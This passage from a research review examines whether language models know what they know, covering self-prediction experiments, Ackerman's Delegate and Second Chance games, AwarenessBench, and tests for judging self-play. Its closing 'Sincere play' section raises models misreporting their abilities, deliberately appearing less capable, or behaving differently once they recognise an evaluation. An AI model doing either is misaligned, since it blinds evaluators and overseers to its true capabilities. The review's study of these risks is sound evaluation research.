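3. They fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of facts about the first model.
4. They asked both models about the first model's replies in six sets of tasks that they had kept out of the training. Neither model could write out any reasoning first.

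If both models rely only on the facts they learned in training, the first should have no consistent advantage.

| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one model being stronger. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points. Before this training, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common reply, so the ability had to be trained.

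Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change that behaviour. None of these examples asked the model how it would reply to a prompt, but they changed how it replied to other prompts. Where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new reply 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent of the time. The predictions had partly adjusted to the new behaviour, as self-knowledge also needs to if training continues.

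The ability was narrow. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its reply internally and then identifying the property, which would be hard to do for a long text. A model also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether it would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" Llama was 74.5 percent accurate about itself, and GPT-4o was 76.5 percent accurate about Llama. Training mostly didn't improve the models' results on other tests of self-knowledge.

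Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how common the advantage is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from those of models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also showed it.

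Predicting a reply is also easier than predicting whether it will be correct, which depends on facts outside the model. A model could predict with certainty that it would answer "1948" without being able to tell whether 1948 is right. Working out the reply internally might still reveal uncertainty if the model detected that its probability was spread over several years, but it wouldn't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

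### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models by their decisions instead of their stated confidence. He borrowed the idea from research on animals, which can't describe how sure they are but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game:

1. The model takes a baseline test, which shows which questions it gets right.
2. It reads a record of 50 other questions that shows how often a teammate was right.
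3. For each new question, it either answers or delegates to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team.

Suppose the model and the teammate each get half the questions right, and the teammate is equally likely to be right on any of them. A model with perfect self-knowledge would answer the half it knows and delegate the rest, so the team would get 75 percent right.

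A model that delegates whatever looks hard would also tend to keep the questions it knows. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the influence of others. He controlled for the question's subject, its length, the share of its characters that aren't letters, and either human-rated difficulty or the type of answer. When a model's word probabilities were available, he also controlled for its estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

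Many models passed, but the correlations were weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between correctness on the baseline test and the decision to answer was 0.3, which accounts for about 9 percent of the remaining variation. The correlation between the model's uncertainty on the baseline test and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This second measure is easier to do well on because a model can score highly by acting on its uncertainty even when that uncertainty poorly predicts its errors. Newer models generally did better, though few succeeded on all four sets.

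How hard a question looked often influenced the decision to delegate at least as much as the model's own record did. Nearly 30 percent of the surface features that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 8.6 points on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Poor self-knowledge only partly explains the other models' results. Some did not readily delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves. The game therefore measures how readily a model gives up a question as well as its self-knowledge.

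Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, scored by the abstention rule described earlier with a threshold of 0.5. In this version, the models' decisions followed the apparent difficulty of the questions more closely than in the Delegate Game, which suggests that a model can learn a fair amount of sensible-looking abstention from surface features alone.

His controls account only for the features he measured. A stricter test would also control for another model's results on the same questions, since those would capture whatever makes a question hard for models in general.

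### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, without its original answer. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that this answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and give a different answer.

Models change some answers whenever a prompt changes, so the results were compared with a neutral version that says the first answer was lost in transmission. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 percent in the game, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.5.

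A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. The checks for these strategies were possible only in models that reveal their word probabilities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its reasoning mode off, passed them all on one. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

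The pattern of success across models differed from the pattern in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence in it seem to be separate skills. A challenger that exposes confident errors would mainly train the skill of judging confidence.

### A yes-or-no test

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, include a direct test of the knowledge boundary. A model answers 453 difficult questions from GPQA and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. In a separate conversation, it sees each question again and says whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which this verdict matches the result:

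(right answers with a "yes" + wrong answers with a "no") ÷ all questions

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right. It would score 70 by always saying "no" and 30 by always saying "yes". Flipping a coin would score 50 on average, whatever the model's accuracy, although Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2. On questions this hard, a model that usually says "no" can get a good score without being able to tell which questions it will get right.

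They also gave 15 of the questions to people. The models' self-awareness scores for that subset appear to come from this task alone, because nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of answers out of 75 (15 questions asked five times). If so, the 18 models, all from 2024 and 2025, scored from 29.3% (Claude 3 Haiku) to 62.7% (o4-mini) on this task, with a median of 48.7%. Twelve scored below the 50% that coin flips would average. Fifteen questions are too few to rank the models, but overconfidence would produce low scores on hard questions.

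Li and colleagues report that even the lowest-scoring group of people outscored the median model by 50.6 percent on self-awareness. The main study didn't test whether people could recognise their own writing but gave them a fixed score of 100 percent for it, so the result may overstate how much better people are at knowing their limits.

These experiments suggest four requirements for any claim that self-play has improved a model's self-knowledge.

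### Gains on questions the challenger did not write

After self-play, the answerer may only have learned patterns in the challenger's questions. One test is to compare it, on independent questions, with a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. To pass, the answerer should have a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than the copy. If only the Brier score improves, the answerer may just have lowered all its confidences by the same amount.

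The evidence on whether self-knowledge transfers to new tasks is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues studied P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, and found that its ranking of questions transferred better than the probabilities themselves. KnowRL's gains on outside questions were on questions that nobody can answer. Eisenstein and colleagues' cooperative game didn't improve the model's closed-book ranking on the two question sets left out of training.

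The most encouraging result comes from a predictor that doesn't use self-play. *Generalized Correctness Models* describes training Qwen3-8B to predict whether an answer was correct, using marked answers from eight models. On a new dataset, this predictor ranked answers better than one trained on that dataset. Its calibration was worse until the researchers adjusted its confidence using 5 percent of the new data. A developer could make the same adjustment after self-play, but would need marked answers to questions like those users ask.

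### An advantage over an outside predictor

A model's advantage over an outside model in predicting its own correctness is hard to measure, because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* reports that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. An outside model could therefore predict another model's results with about 80 percent accuracy just by assuming they matched its own.

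The researchers therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using internal states recorded after either that model or the other had read the question. They trained the classifiers on all kinds of questions but tested them only on the disagreements, because a classifier trained only on disagreements could predict success wherever the other model failed.

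On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, by about 5 percent. They gave no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers of the network, as expected if it came from retrieving a stored fact. Models therefore seem to have some private information about which facts they know. However, the classifiers read this information directly from the internal states, and a model may not use it when it reports its confidence.

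*Generalized Correctness Models* reports that Llama3-70B was no better than Qwen2.5-72B at predicting whether Llama would get an examination question right. Both were trained to make this prediction without seeing Llama's answer. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 percent. The comparison used all the questions, including those that were hard or easy for both models, which could have hidden a small advantage for Llama.

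To pass, the trained answerer should predict its own results on disagreement questions better than an outside model that learned from the same marked answers. Its lead should also be larger after self-play than before, since the earlier results suggest that a small lead may exist without self-play.

A model that fails this test might still give users helpful warnings, but a developer could then get the same benefit from a separate predictor, which might be simpler to build. On exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter predictor trained on eight models' answers had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama3-70B's own confidence.

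### Survival of later training

Training a model further after self-play can make its self-knowledge outdated, as happened to Wang and colleagues' confidence estimator. Yona and colleagues call this a paradox for any method that uses a fixed set of examples to teach a model to doubt its answers.

A developer could test for this with 1,000 obscure facts that the answerer gets wrong after self-play. The developer would pick 500 at random, train the answerer on ordinary text that teaches them without any statements of confidence, and then ask about all 1,000. Because the 500 were chosen at random, the two halves would look equally hard. A copy of the model saved before this training, or an outside predictor that hadn't seen the new text, would have an expected AUROC of about 0.5 in telling the taught facts from the others.

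The answerer would pass if its confidence rose on the facts it had learned and stayed low on the others. For example, it might state 80 percent confidence on the half it was taught and 20 percent on the other half, and be right about that often in each. The developer should also include facts that the model used to know, to see whether its confidence falls when it forgets them.

Binder and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test. It shows that when a model's behaviour changes, its predictions about itself can adapt without new labels, but those predictions were about features of short replies, not whether the replies were true.

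### No gain bought by refusing more

A model can always reduce its errors by declining more questions. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, and that models may never perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25 percent of questions wrong and calculated how many right answers it would lose by declining enough questions to cut its errors to 5 percent.

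| AUROC of the model's confidence | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

If errors count as a share of all questions, the model in the first row would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. Yona and colleagues collected AUROCs from earlier research on factual questions, and most fell between 0.70 and 0.85, so a real model would lose many correct answers even if it were well calibrated.

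A developer can test whether self-play has improved a model's self-knowledge by plotting right answers against errors at every level of caution and comparing methods at the same error rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong before self-play, and could reach 45 right and 15 wrong by declining whenever its confidence is low. If self-play also produces 45 right and 15 wrong, it has added nothing. If it produces 52 right and 15 wrong, the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or has learned more facts. To tell which, the developer should also make the model answer every question before and after self-play and check whether its accuracy is the same.

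Some methods that don't use an opponent have done better than a model's own confidence ratings. With the error rate held at 5 percent, the predictor in *Generalized Correctness Models* allowed 30 percent more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence did. Terven and colleagues' selector also outperformed calibrated self-ratings on TriviaQA.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge doubtful answers than withhold them. They judge a hedge by whether it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which shows in how often the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again. This preserves useful guesses, but a model that gives the same wrong year every time can state it confidently and still meet the standard. They call such errors honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can fix them. This kind of hedging therefore can't replace a test against an answer key.

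### Sincere play

A model with a reason to misreport its abilities could pass a game that assumes sincere play. One reply is that behaviour with something at stake is harder to fake than a verbal report, because a model can lose its team a point by delegating a question it could have answered but may lose nothing by misstating its confidence. Ackerman found that, compared with stated confidence, decisions in the Delegate Game depended less on surface features and in most cases followed the model's baseline uncertainty more closely.

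That comparison shows that decisions can be more informative when models play sincerely, but not that they are hard to fake. Points deter misreporting only if the model's incentive to earn them is stronger than any incentive to appear less capable. Li and colleagues also warn that a model able to recognise an evaluation could behave differently during it.
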